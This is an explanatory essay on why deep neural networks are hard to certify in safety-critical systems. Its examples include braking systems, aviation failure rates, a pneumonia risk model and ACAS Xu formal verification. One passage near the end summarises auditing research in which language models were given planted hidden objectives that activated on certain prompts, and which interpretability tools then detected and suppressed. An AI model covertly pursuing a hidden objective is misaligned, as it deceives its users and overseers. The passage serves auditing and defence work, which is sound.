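# Deep neural networks as components of engineered systems: what can and cannot be guaranteed

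## What engineers require of a component, and why a neural network does not supply it

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many layers of numerical weights. A training procedure sets these weights using a large body of data, so nobody writes them by hand. These networks now detect pedestrians in camera images, read X-rays and write software. In these uses, the network is usually one component of a larger engineered system that also includes sensors, motors, ordinary programs and people.

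Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure could hurt somebody. They have decades of practice in building such systems out of parts, and they rely on guarantees to do it. A guarantee is a justified claim that a stated property holds for every input in a stated range, or that it fails no more often than a stated rate. Engineers can usually get one for a valve or a page of code. A deep network is closer to a black box, because anyone can observe its outputs but people can't usefully explain them by examining its internal workings. This makes guarantees hard to get, and much of the engineering around networks consists of finding out which ones are still available.

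### Building a brake that people can trust

*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses a car that brakes by itself in an emergency as its running example. In a version with nothing learned from data, a radar measures the distance to the car in front, a short program compares distance and closing speed with a threshold, and a brake controller turns the program's command into hydraulic pressure.

Engineers start with the possible harms and work back to the components. A car, for example, might fail to brake when it should, or brake hard on a clear road and be hit by the lorry behind. For each hazard, engineers estimate the risk, which combines how often the hazard would occur and how bad it would be. They then compare the risk with a tolerable level, which cannot be calculated. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) leaves that level to be settled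 through debate among engineers, companies, regulators and the public.

If the risk is too high, engineers have to reduce it through the design. They divide the system into components, give each one a share of the allowed risk, and write that share down as requirements. The requirements for the brake controller might be that it reaches 90 percent of full pressure within 150 milliseconds of a command, at any temperature from −40 to 85 °C, and that it applies pressure without a command at most once in a specified number of million hours. These figures are made up, but the form is standard. An engineer who has never met the person who wrote the requirements can test the controller on a bench and find out whether it meets them.

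That check is called verification, and it establishes whether the part meets its specification. Validation comes later and establishes whether the assembled car is the right system for the job. Engineers draw the sequence as a V. The left arm runs down from system requirements to component requirements, the components are built at the bottom, and the right arm runs up through tests of each part, then of parts joined together, then of the whole. The evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Monitoring continues after the car is on the road.

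All of this assumes that somebody can write down what a part has to do. Rueß and Burton list other assumptions: a human operator to fall back on, deterministic behaviour (so that a repeated test gives the same result), a well-defined operating context, and complete specifications before operation starts. The radar brake meets most of these but already breaks the first, since an emergency stop is over before a driver could step in.

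### One in a billion

The most explicit limits on how often a part may fail come from aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to makers of large aeroplanes, sets a separate limit for each class of failure.

| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
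| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ |

The last row is the source of "one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours", but the figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the aeroplane as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how regulators derived it. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of accidents, or about four per 10 million flight hours. To improve on this, regulators set a limit for all systems together of less than one accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, so they divided 10⁻⁷ by 100 to get a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each.

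Nobody can test a part for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers rely on argument to show that a system will fail no more than about once in that time. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single part will fail, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic. A catastrophe then takes at least two failures. If two brake channels each fail once in 30,000 hours, and fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is about one in a billion. Two ordinary parts can therefore make a very reliable system, but only if their failures are independent. So the FAA wants systems isolated from one another, and it does not generally accept a calculation alone as proof.

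The FAA exempts single failures of aeroplane wheel brakes from the probability analysis, because they could happen in such diverse circumstances that nobody can determine their frequency. Another rule limits their effect instead, by requiring that a single failure at most double the braked stopping distance. Engineers who cannot determine how often a part will fail can sometimes still limit the effect of a failure, and this is often the more promising approach when a system contains a neural network.

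### Where a network's behaviour comes from

If the car must also brake for pedestrians, radar and a threshold are not enough, so engineers add a camera and train a network to find people in its images.

They collect a large number of pictures, and human annotators draw a box around each pedestrian and label it. The training algorithm feeds a picture through the network and compares the output with the label. From the difference it computes a loss, a number that grows with every missed person, wrong class or misplaced box. It then shifts each of the network's millions or billions of weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next pictures. Write θ for the weights, f(x; θ) for the network's output on picture x, and y for the correct label. With n labelled examples, training searches for the θ that minimises

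L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ loss( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ).

Nothing in the formula describes a pedestrian, so the network has to learn what to treat as one from the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other firms, explains that instructions determine the behaviour of a classical algorithm, whereas data determine that of a learned one. It distinguishes three errors that learning from data can introduce. Approximation error occurs when no setting of the weights reproduces the true relation between pictures and people. Estimation error occurs because the examples are only a sample, so the best setting for them is not the best for the world. Optimisation error occurs when the search stops short of the best setting it could have found. All three can occur even if the training program has no bugs.

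Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that an ordinary loss averages over examples and counts each one the same. Safety engineers weight how often a failure occurs by how severe it is. In training, a thousand images of adults on sunny pavements will outweigh one image of a child stepping out between parked vans, unless someone anticipated that case and gave the image extra weight.

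Even a loss of zero on the training pictures would guarantee nothing about the network's output on the next picture. Some theorems bound the error on new data, but the National Academies observe that they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice. A typical assumption is that new pictures are drawn independently from the same source as the training pictures.

### What breaks

The first thing a neural network lacks is a testable requirement. Engineers can test whether a brake meets the requirement "Reach 90 percent of full pressure within 150 milliseconds". They have no such test for "Report a pedestrian whenever there is one in the image", because the network receives only pixel values and nobody can define a pedestrian in those terms. The National Academies make the same point about a car in an image. Abrecht and colleagues similarly note that engineers can specify a junction by its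 lanes, lights and weather, but that the possible combinations of pixel values are practically infinite. The training set therefore serves as the specification, and it is always incomplete. For inputs it doesn't cover, safety depends on a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between two examples should get an answer between theirs. Networks can violate this badly. A change too small for the eye to notice made one well-known network classify a school bus as an ostrich. On a standard benchmark of resistance to such attacks, the best accuracy the National Academies reported was not much above 70 percent.

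Engineers also need to be able to trace a fault to its cause. When the radar brake acts late, an engineer can trace the error to a line of code and that line to a requirement, then correct it and run the test again. A neural network has no such line. Researchers can see that it extracts useful features from images, but they have trouble establishing how it delimits those features, so inspection does not reveal what it missed. One classifier that separated bears from dogs turned out to depend on the snow in the background. Testing it on more pictures of the same sort would not have exposed this, because it would have classified them accurately too.

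This also causes problems beyond the component. Engineers reason about a large system by replacing each part with a short, true statement of what it does. Bencomo, Cabot and colleagues (2024) write that learned components often work as "the opposite of composable abstractions", so methods that assure a system from statements about its parts do not carry over directly. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a range, can supply some of those statements for small networks. The National Academies judge that these methods do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing for those.

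Neural networks have much higher error rates in tests than safety engineers are used to. The National Academies compare 97.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, which they give as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough because the 97.0 percent comes from a 2019 paper, the first rate is per photograph and the second per hour, and one missed frame seldom causes a crash when the camera delivers many every second. But the gap is about seven and a half orders of magnitude, and improving accuracy to 99.9 percent would close only one and a half of them. Engineers also cannot multiply the error probabilities of successive frames, as they did for the two brake channels, because the errors are not independent. If the network misses a man in a dark coat at dusk, it will probably miss him in the next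 frame for the same reason.

The National Academies conclude that learning alone will not close the gap and that the rest of the system must be designed to tolerate the network's errors. For example, a car can use radar to detect obstacles that its camera system misses. The network can also output a calibrated uncertainty, meaning that answers it gives 99 percent probability should be right 99 times in 100. The car can then slow down to get a better look when the uncertainty about an object 100 metres ahead is high.

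Some errors do no harm. Abrecht and colleagues imagine a new kind of road sign that orders drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that means stop, the car still stops. The same error rate can be tolerable in one vehicle and lethal in another, depending on how the rest of the vehicle uses the output.

An error rate measured in tests holds only for data like the test data. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use, has several sources. The training set may contain few examples of some conditions, such as stop signs in a snowstorm. Engineers may have simulated the rare and dangerous scenes, and simulations differ from real streets. The mix of cases may also change. A medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital does worse at a hospital that treats mostly veterans, because training favored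 accuracy on common cases over rare ones. New kinds of objects can also appear after the training data is collected. Electric scooters appeared after many driving datasets were complete, and a detector trained on those datasets would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian, so a braking system that assumes walking pace would mispredict the rider's position.

The natural remedy is to detect unfamiliar inputs and respond to them cautiously. Novelty detectors compare the network's internal representation of a new object with those of familiar ones, but a network learns only the features that its training task requires. If wheels never helped it tell people from lamp posts, it may have no feature for wheels and so represent a scooter rider and a pedestrian identically. Detectors are also hard to test, because engineers who collect novel examples will usually want to train on them. They can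 hold some back, but they must then assume that these resemble the novel inputs the system will meet later, and the National Academies stress that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. The same problem affects any learned detector that has to decide whether a car is still inside its operational design domain, the conditions of place, weather and traffic its makers designed it for.

The National Academies concluded that learned components, as of the end of 2024, fell short of safety-critical standards. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington policy institute, reached the same conclusion in March 2026, reporting that benchmark scores had kept rising without matching gains in real-world reliability or performance guarantees. It cites the National Academies for this point, so it is more an update than separate evidence.

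### Three objectives for the whole system

Car buyers care about how the whole machine performs, rather than the accuracy of its pedestrian detector alone. For present purposes, what they want can be reduced to three objectives, and a black-box component makes each harder to meet in a different way.

The first requirement is resilience. *System Resilience*, by Brtis, Cureton and colleagues, gives systems engineers' working definition: "the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity". A system can avoid the adversity, withstand it or recover from it, and if it must lose some capability, it should do so gracefully. Cars have two hydraulic brake circuits, so that a leak in one leaves the other working. Designers could plan for this because they know the ways a circuit fails. Fluid escapes, pressure falls, and a gauge shows the drop. Engineers have no such list of failure modes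 for a neural network. It can fail while all its hardware works, and a wrong output looks just like a right one. Adding a second network helps only if it fails on different images, which is hard to show without seeing how the networks work internally.

The second objective is that the system should take few unintended actions, meaning actions its designers and users did not want, whether or not a part has broken. An example is braking hard for a shadow. With the radar brake, an engineer can read from the program every combination of distance and speed that triggers a stop. For the network, the engineer would need the set of all images on which it will report a pedestrian, and nobody can write that set down or search it exhaustively.

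Acknowledgement of consequences is a less familiar objective. The system should register what its actions have done, including any harm, and then act and report accordingly. Parts of this are already established practice. The FAA's principles of fail-safe design include warning the crew of failures and being able to check a component's condition. A brake controller can compare the pressure it commanded with the pressure it measures, and light a warning lamp when they disagree. A pedestrian detector outputs boxes, which don't record whether an earlier box was wrong or whether the car has since struck somebody. Engineers have to build another part to establish that. Investigators will later want to know why the output was wrong, and the National Academies list tracing an error to the training data, or to a departure from the operational domain, among the abilities that still need research.

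### Emergence, and a doubt about the word

A system can miss all three objectives even if it has no learned components and every part works as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999 and sent nothing after its descent began. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* explains that a magnetic sensor in each of the lander's three legs detected contact with the ground, and that this signal started the shutdown of the descent engines. But the legs unfolded during the descent, which could jolt the sensors into sending a brief false signal. Engineers knew about these false signals, but according to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001), neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for immunity to them. The flight computer therefore treated the false signal as a landing and cut the engines about 130 feet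 (40 metres) above the ground. Spaceflight Now reported an impact at about 50 miles an hour.

This explanation is a reconstruction, because the lander transmitted no data during its descent. In *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the review board for JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, had little doubt about this cause but could not exclude others. Its main recommendation for the next lander was to transmit data during descent. The board also found that a team of more than 50 senior engineers had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure before the landing, but the contractor's account of the software and its testing had reassured them.

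Engineers call this emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of the whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and is not visible in any part alone. Each of the sensor, the leg and the software was judged sound, but their interaction caused the crash.

In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby suspects that the word "emergent" is "more glitter than substance". A traffic jam looks emergent until someone adds to the model the rule that fast cars stuck behind slow ones must brake, which makes the jam an ordinary consequence. Rushby attributes all such failures to ignorance and describes two ways a system of verified parts can fail. Engineers may never have thought of a property they turn out to care about. Or they may have shown that A and B together do what they should, without noticing that a third part, C, can disturb the exchange between them. Mars Polar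 Lander closely fits the second pattern, with the unfolding leg as C, disturbing the exchange between the sensor and the software that together stopped the engines on touchdown.

Others, such as Rueß and Burton, use the idea in a stronger sense, calling a system complex when its interactions produce behaviour that nobody could have predicted from the parts and their interactions alone. The lander does not meet that standard, because its engineers had documented the failure in advance. Rushby's argument is more convincing in this case, and "unforeseen interaction" would describe the failure as well as "emergence" does. He accepts that it may be useful to treat such failures as a separate kind in a complicated enough system. One reason is that the terms used to state a system's goals may not apply to its components. A car's main safety goal is to avoid collisions, but "collision" has no meaning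 for a brake, a steering rack or an accelerator, so a complete set of component requirements can still omit that goal.

Rushby's diagnosis also shows why a neural network makes surprises harder to rule out. To rule them out, engineers would need to know every requirement they will care about, every interaction among the components, and every behaviour of each component. They could have listed every behaviour of the lander's leg sensor, and someone had measured the transient, but no one can list every behaviour of a network that reads camera images.

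## A pneumonia model that was withheld because nobody could see what it had learned

In the mid-1990s a group of American researchers built several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The most accurate was a neural network, but the group decided it was too risky to use on real patients. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, explained the decision in 2015 in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In that paper, he, Lou and colleagues reanalyzed the old records with a kind of model that people can read.

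### How accurate the network was

Pneumonia caused more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 inpatients from 78 hospitals. The researchers hoped to identify patients who could safely recover at home, where treatment is cheaper and usually more comfortable. Each record held 46 facts about the patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

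The network's results differed little from those of the other models in that comparison. The researchers selected the patients with the lowest predicted risk under each model and counted how many had died. Whether they selected 10% of the patients or 60%, the models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other.

Caruana and colleagues report a much wider gap on a second set of records, where the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that gives each variable one weight and adds up the results. The two scores match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used 2,287 patients and counted death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as dire outcomes.

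Both figures are areas under the ROC curve. A model gives every patient a risk score, and a hospital admits those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the patients who will do badly, but also admits more who would have been fine. At one threshold in the 2005 study, the network flagged 74 of the 79 test patients who had a dire outcome, along with 218 of the 607 who did not. The curve plots the first proportion against the second for every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who did badly has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did well. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

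The figures are correct, but they make the network look better than it was. Logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 patients but only 0.774 when trained on all 1,601, possibly because of how the researchers selected its variables. A program that learned readable rules scored 0.851, and the test was too small to distinguish that from the network's 0.863. Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead over logistic regression at only about 0.02 on the 14,199 inpatients.

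### The asthma rule

The rule learner produced rules of the form "if the patient is under 23 and has enough oxygen in the blood, predict survival". One rule linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors would expect the opposite, but the records did contain this pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

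The trouble starts when a hospital uses such a model to decide whom to admit. What a model learns from the records can be written as

P(death | patient) = Σ P(death | patient, care) · P(care | patient),

where the sum runs over the kinds of care a patient might get. The last factor is the hospitals' own past practice. Suppose that 5 percent of asthma patients die if they go to intensive care and 25 percent die if they stay at home (both numbers are made up). Nearly all of them went to intensive care, so the model learns a risk of about 5 percent, well below the average of 11 percent. The hospital then sends its low-risk patients home, including those with asthma. They no longer get intensive care, and their risk rises to 25 percent. The prediction was accurate until somebody acted on it.

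In 1997 Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption that fails here: that a patient who was very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They needed it because their database contained only inpatients, and they could not ethically send seriously ill people home at random to test it. Testing on held-out records could not expose the error, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients.

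The 2005 study included people treated at home, but Cooper and colleagues still had to make a similar assumption. The network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, five of whom had dire outcomes. Doctors actually sent home 280, and five of those had dire outcomes. From these figures, Cooper and colleagues estimated that the network could save almost $1.5 billion a year. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. The researchers called the analysis preliminary for reasons like this.

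If an asthma patient were sent home and died, that would clearly be an unintended action, even though no part of the system had broken. The hospital might not find out unless it followed up the patients it had sent home and compared their outcomes with the predictions.

Caruana and colleagues list several ways the group could have repaired the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthma patients or removing the asthma variable. The group withheld the network because they did not know what else it had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get unusually intensive treatment, and the network might have learned to send them home. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but there it was a single negative weight, which an analyst could set to zero or make positive. So the group went ahead with logistic regression and other readable models.

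Their case against the network was the inference that a more accurate model must have found any pattern the rule learner had found. They could have checked the effect of asthma directly by switching that variable on and off and watching the network's output. This test works well once somebody suspects a particular variable, but it is much less useful for finding problems nobody has thought of. The effect of one variable in a network can depend on all the others, and the number of combinations is enormous.

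### Curves that a doctor can correct

The model that Caruana and colleagues built in 2015 is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. For a patient with variables x₁, x₂ and so on, and a probability of death p, it has the form

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of dying. Each fⱼ is a curve for one variable and can take any shape the data support, whereas logistic regression allows only a straight line. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of variables, and a doctor can view it as a coloured map. The training procedure fits the single curves first, then looks for pairs that explain the remaining variation. For pneumonia it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so there are 56 plots in total, 46 curves and 10 maps.

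To score a patient, the model reads a value off each curve and adds these values to a baseline of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. If everything else is average, an 86-year-old with that fever scores at least about −0.85, which corresponds to a risk of about 30 percent or more. A doctor who doubts the result can see how much each curve contributed to it.

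This did not reduce accuracy. The additive model reached an area of 0.857 on the inpatient records, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the best of the less readable methods in the same comparison. Caruana and colleagues did not rerun the old network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put it at about 0.86, so the two models were probably close in accuracy.

The asthma pattern turned up again, this time in a graph that a doctor could recognise as wrong. The doctor can delete the curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it does not bias the predictions as a whole, because every curve averages zero over the training patients. If the doctor redraws it, anyone can then confirm that asthma never lowers the score for any possible patient by checking that curve and any pairwise term that includes asthma. For a neural network, a guarantee like this,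 which covers every input, requires a mathematical proof.

This guarantee covers only the model, though. Doctors have to use medical knowledge to decide how far to raise the asthma curve, because the records contain little evidence of what happens to asthma patients without intensive care. They also have to notice which curves need correcting. In this model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause as for asthma but left the question open. They warn against reading any of the curves as cause and effect, since adding or removing a related variable and retraining the model can change a curve's shape.

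Models also get harder to read as they grow. The same group built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 variables. It was about as accurate as the best unreadable method, but it had more than 4,000 terms, which is too many curves for anyone to study. The researchers sorted the terms by how much each one added to a given patient's risk and looked at the top few. That explains one prediction well, but it would not reliably reveal a bad curve that affects only a few patients, which is the kind of problem that made them withhold the network.

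### Should hospitals and courts use black boxes at all?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models wherever they can. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful variables. For example, COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, takes more than 130 inputs, but a list of three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

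Rudin also gives a reason to expect that simple, accurate models often exist. A finite data set usually allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, and if there are enough of them, some are probably simple. This is a conjecture about real data sets, but the pneumonia results fit it well, since eight very different models performed nearly alike.

The usual alternative is to keep the black box and add a second model that explains it. Rudin objects that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the black box on every input, the hospital could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor can't tell which patients those are. Even when the explanation makes the same prediction as the black box, it can use different features. Age and criminal record correlate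 with race in the court data, so an explanation might reproduce a model's predictions by using race when the model doesn't.

Rudin concludes from this that regulators could forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require sellers of black boxes to report how well readable models do on the same task.

Opponents of a general preference for readable models argue that medicine has never required doctors to know why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and nobody is yet sure why lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also done a lot of harm by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because of a theory about how cancer returns, which clinical trials eventually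 showed was wrong. These opponents think a hospital should judge a model as it judges a drug, by whether it has been shown to work for a stated use. They add that if the black box is more accurate, choosing the readable model means more missed diagnoses.

They also argue that, in the asthma case, the network was right about who would die under the care hospitals were giving, and that the mistake was using its predictions to judge who would die without that care. Their remedy is to test a model on the exact decision it will inform and forbid other uses. A readable model might even make the mistake more likely, because people who understand a curve are tempted to treat the relationship it shows as causal.

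This is a good diagnosis of what went wrong, and it applies to readable models as much as to networks. The comparison with drugs is strongest where a trial can measure the outcome directly and the black box is more accurate. But the argument is a weaker objection to Rudin's proposed rule than it might seem, because the rule applies only when a readable model performs equally well. A hospital that uses the readable model then loses no accuracy and has a chance to find errors before they hurt anyone.

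Trials also mostly measure averages, so they can miss harm to a small group such as patients with asthma. Cooper and colleagues cite a trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors a model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without apparent harm. Imagine a trial of that size in which half the patients are treated with the help of a flawed model. Suppose one in 50 of them belongs to a group that is wrongly sent home because of the model's predictions, and that this raises their risk of death by 20 percentage points. If the death rate were otherwise 11 percent, about 95 of these roughly 870 patients would die anyway, and the model's error would add three or four deaths. The trial would probably miss so small an increase, but somebody reading the model's curves might notice the error.

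Rudin's case is weaker for images. Each column in a table already means something, so a curve for "age" is informative, but a curve for the brightness of one pixel is useless because the same pixel may show a lung in one X-ray and a shoulder in the next. Using fewer pixels does not help. Somebody has to turn the pixels into meaningful variables, and engineers use the network to do that.

Rudin accepts that simple rules and curves do not carry over to images, and proposes networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. Such a network might classify a bird as a sparrow because its head resembles part of one training picture and its throat resembles part of another. It bases its answer on a weighted sum of these similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as ordinary ones. The design is an improvement because a person can see which examples counted. However,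 the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so the person may still not know why it treats two patches as alike.

Image networks need a check of this kind. Rudin describes one that read chest X-rays and had learned to rely on the word "portable", printed on some images to indicate the type of X-ray machine. This failure is much like the asthma rule, but the data had no column labelled "portable" that someone could notice.

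The value of an imperfect explanation depends on who makes the decision. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, a *Hastings Center Report* reply to critics like Rudin, argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate as a team. That is plausible when a doctor has other evidence and can overrule the model. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the wider debate, finds the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but not for all unexplainable medical AI. A doctor who knows about asthma would probably ignore a low risk score for an asthma patient, whereas an automatic admissions system would act on it.

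### Reading the inside of a large network

Large networks usually have no readable substitute that is equally accurate, so researchers try to read the network itself, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They study the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they turn an input into an output. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few patterns, or features, from a long list. Researchers then try to work out what each feature responds to, and they strengthen or suppress it to see whether the network's behaviour changes.

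These researchers rarely know what a network has learned, so they often test their tools by hiding something in it first. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes training three small add-ons for each of two language models, Mistral and Qwen. Each add-on gave the model a different hidden objective. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert, to argue for Ptolemy's ancient theory of planetary motion, and to slip in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The models pursued these objectives on certain prompts and behaved normally on others.

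The researchers used a catalogue of features from other models that lacked these objectives to reconstruct as much as they could of each altered model's activations, then subtracted the result. The remainder should contain whatever was unique to the altered model. A sparse autoencoder trained on it identified features that were, on average, 5.2 to 21.8 times as active when the model expressed its hidden objective as when it did not. Suppressing these features cut the rate at which the models expressed the objectives from 1.000 to 0.000, averaged over all three objectives and both models. Stronger suppression always reduced the rate further. Suppressing the features only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength, so suppression had to continue while the model was writing.

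This is good evidence that the features drove the planted behaviour, because changing them changed what the model did. It goes further than the 1990s group, who only inferred that their network had learned the asthma pattern. But the researchers knew what they had planted, and they trained the autoencoder on text in which the objective was already visible. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has neither advantage. The score of zero also comes from a limited number of prompts. Even 300 independent tests without a failure would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

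Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses a similar test, measuring how much a tool helps an AI investigator uncover hidden behaviour. It notes that results can vary a lot with how researchers trained the behaviour in, and that it is unclear whether success carries over to behaviour that arises naturally. The asthma pattern arose naturally, from the same records as everything useful the network had learned.

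So far none of this work amounts to a guarantee. A list of features does not cover every input or limit how often the network fails. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, lists as a known problem that retraining a sparse autoencoder from a different random starting point can yield different features. It also warns that partial understanding can create false confidence. An auditor who finds a dangerous feature has a reason to hold the model back, but if the auditor finds nothing, it is hard at present to tell whether the model is safe or the tool missed something. The survey therefore recommends interpretability as one layer of protection among several, used together with tests of the model's behavior.

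## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Examining the inside of a network has not yet produced a guarantee, but engineers can sometimes get one by mathematical proof if the network is small enough. Researchers have often tried such proofs on a set of networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. These networks are close to the best case for formal verification because they are tiny, their inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, and a person can say in a sentence what they should do.

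### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu computes whether an aircraft should turn to avoid another one, the intruder. It uses seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It then selects one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which calls for no turn, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

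The designers used a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions whose results depend partly on chance, to calculate in advance the expected cost of every advisory in each situation. They stored the costs in five tables, one for each possible previous advisory. Each table divides the other six inputs into steps, giving 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12, or nearly 90 million, situations. In flight, the computer finds the entry nearest to the current situation and picks the advisory with the lowest cost.

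These tables take up several gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) explains that this was too much for existing avionics, so researchers trained networks to approximate the costs. They used 45 networks, one for each pairing of the five previous advisories with nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the remaining five inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 neurons, and outputs five costs. Each has about 13,000 weights, so all 45 need roughly a thousandth of the memory. Pagetti (2023) reports a reduction from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes. In simulated encounters, the networks performed as well as the tables.

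The networks were a research compression of an early prototype, and the fielded system does not use them. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) report in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that the operational ACAS Xu relies on certified tables. They also compared five of the 45 research networks with the tables, entry by entry. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of situations where the correct entry was "clear of conflict", meaning no turn, but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where it was a turn. An average over the whole table hides this weakness because so many entries are "clear of conflict". Some of the disagreements may be harmless, such as a weak left turn in place of a strong one, but the comparison does not count those separately.

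### How a proof can cover every input

Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron is therefore in one of two states. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard algorithms can find its highest and lowest values over a range of inputs. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verifier has to avoid checking most of them.

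A toy network shows how. Its single input x is the direction of the intruder, from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). Two neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the output is the cost of doing nothing:

c = 3 − h₁ − h₂.

Suppose that turning always has a score of 1.5 and that the system picks the option with the lower score. To prove that the system will always turn, an engineer must show that c, the other option's score, is greater than 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. Testing a thousand values of x would leave the values between them unchecked.

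The solver *Reluplex* (2017) looks for a counterexample, in this case an x for which c is 1.5 or less. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it lets the input and output of a ReLU disagree for a while and repairs the disagreement later. It might start with x = 0, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.5. These values give c = 1.5 and look like a counterexample, but they are inconsistent, since ReLU(0) is 0. The solver tries to repair them, and if the repairs keep failing, it splits the problem into two cases:

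- If x is zero or more, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so c = 3 − x, which is at least 2.
- If x is zero or less, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so c = 3 + x, which is also at least 2.

Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for every x. In a real network, the solver can often finish without splitting on most neurons. This let *Reluplex* handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

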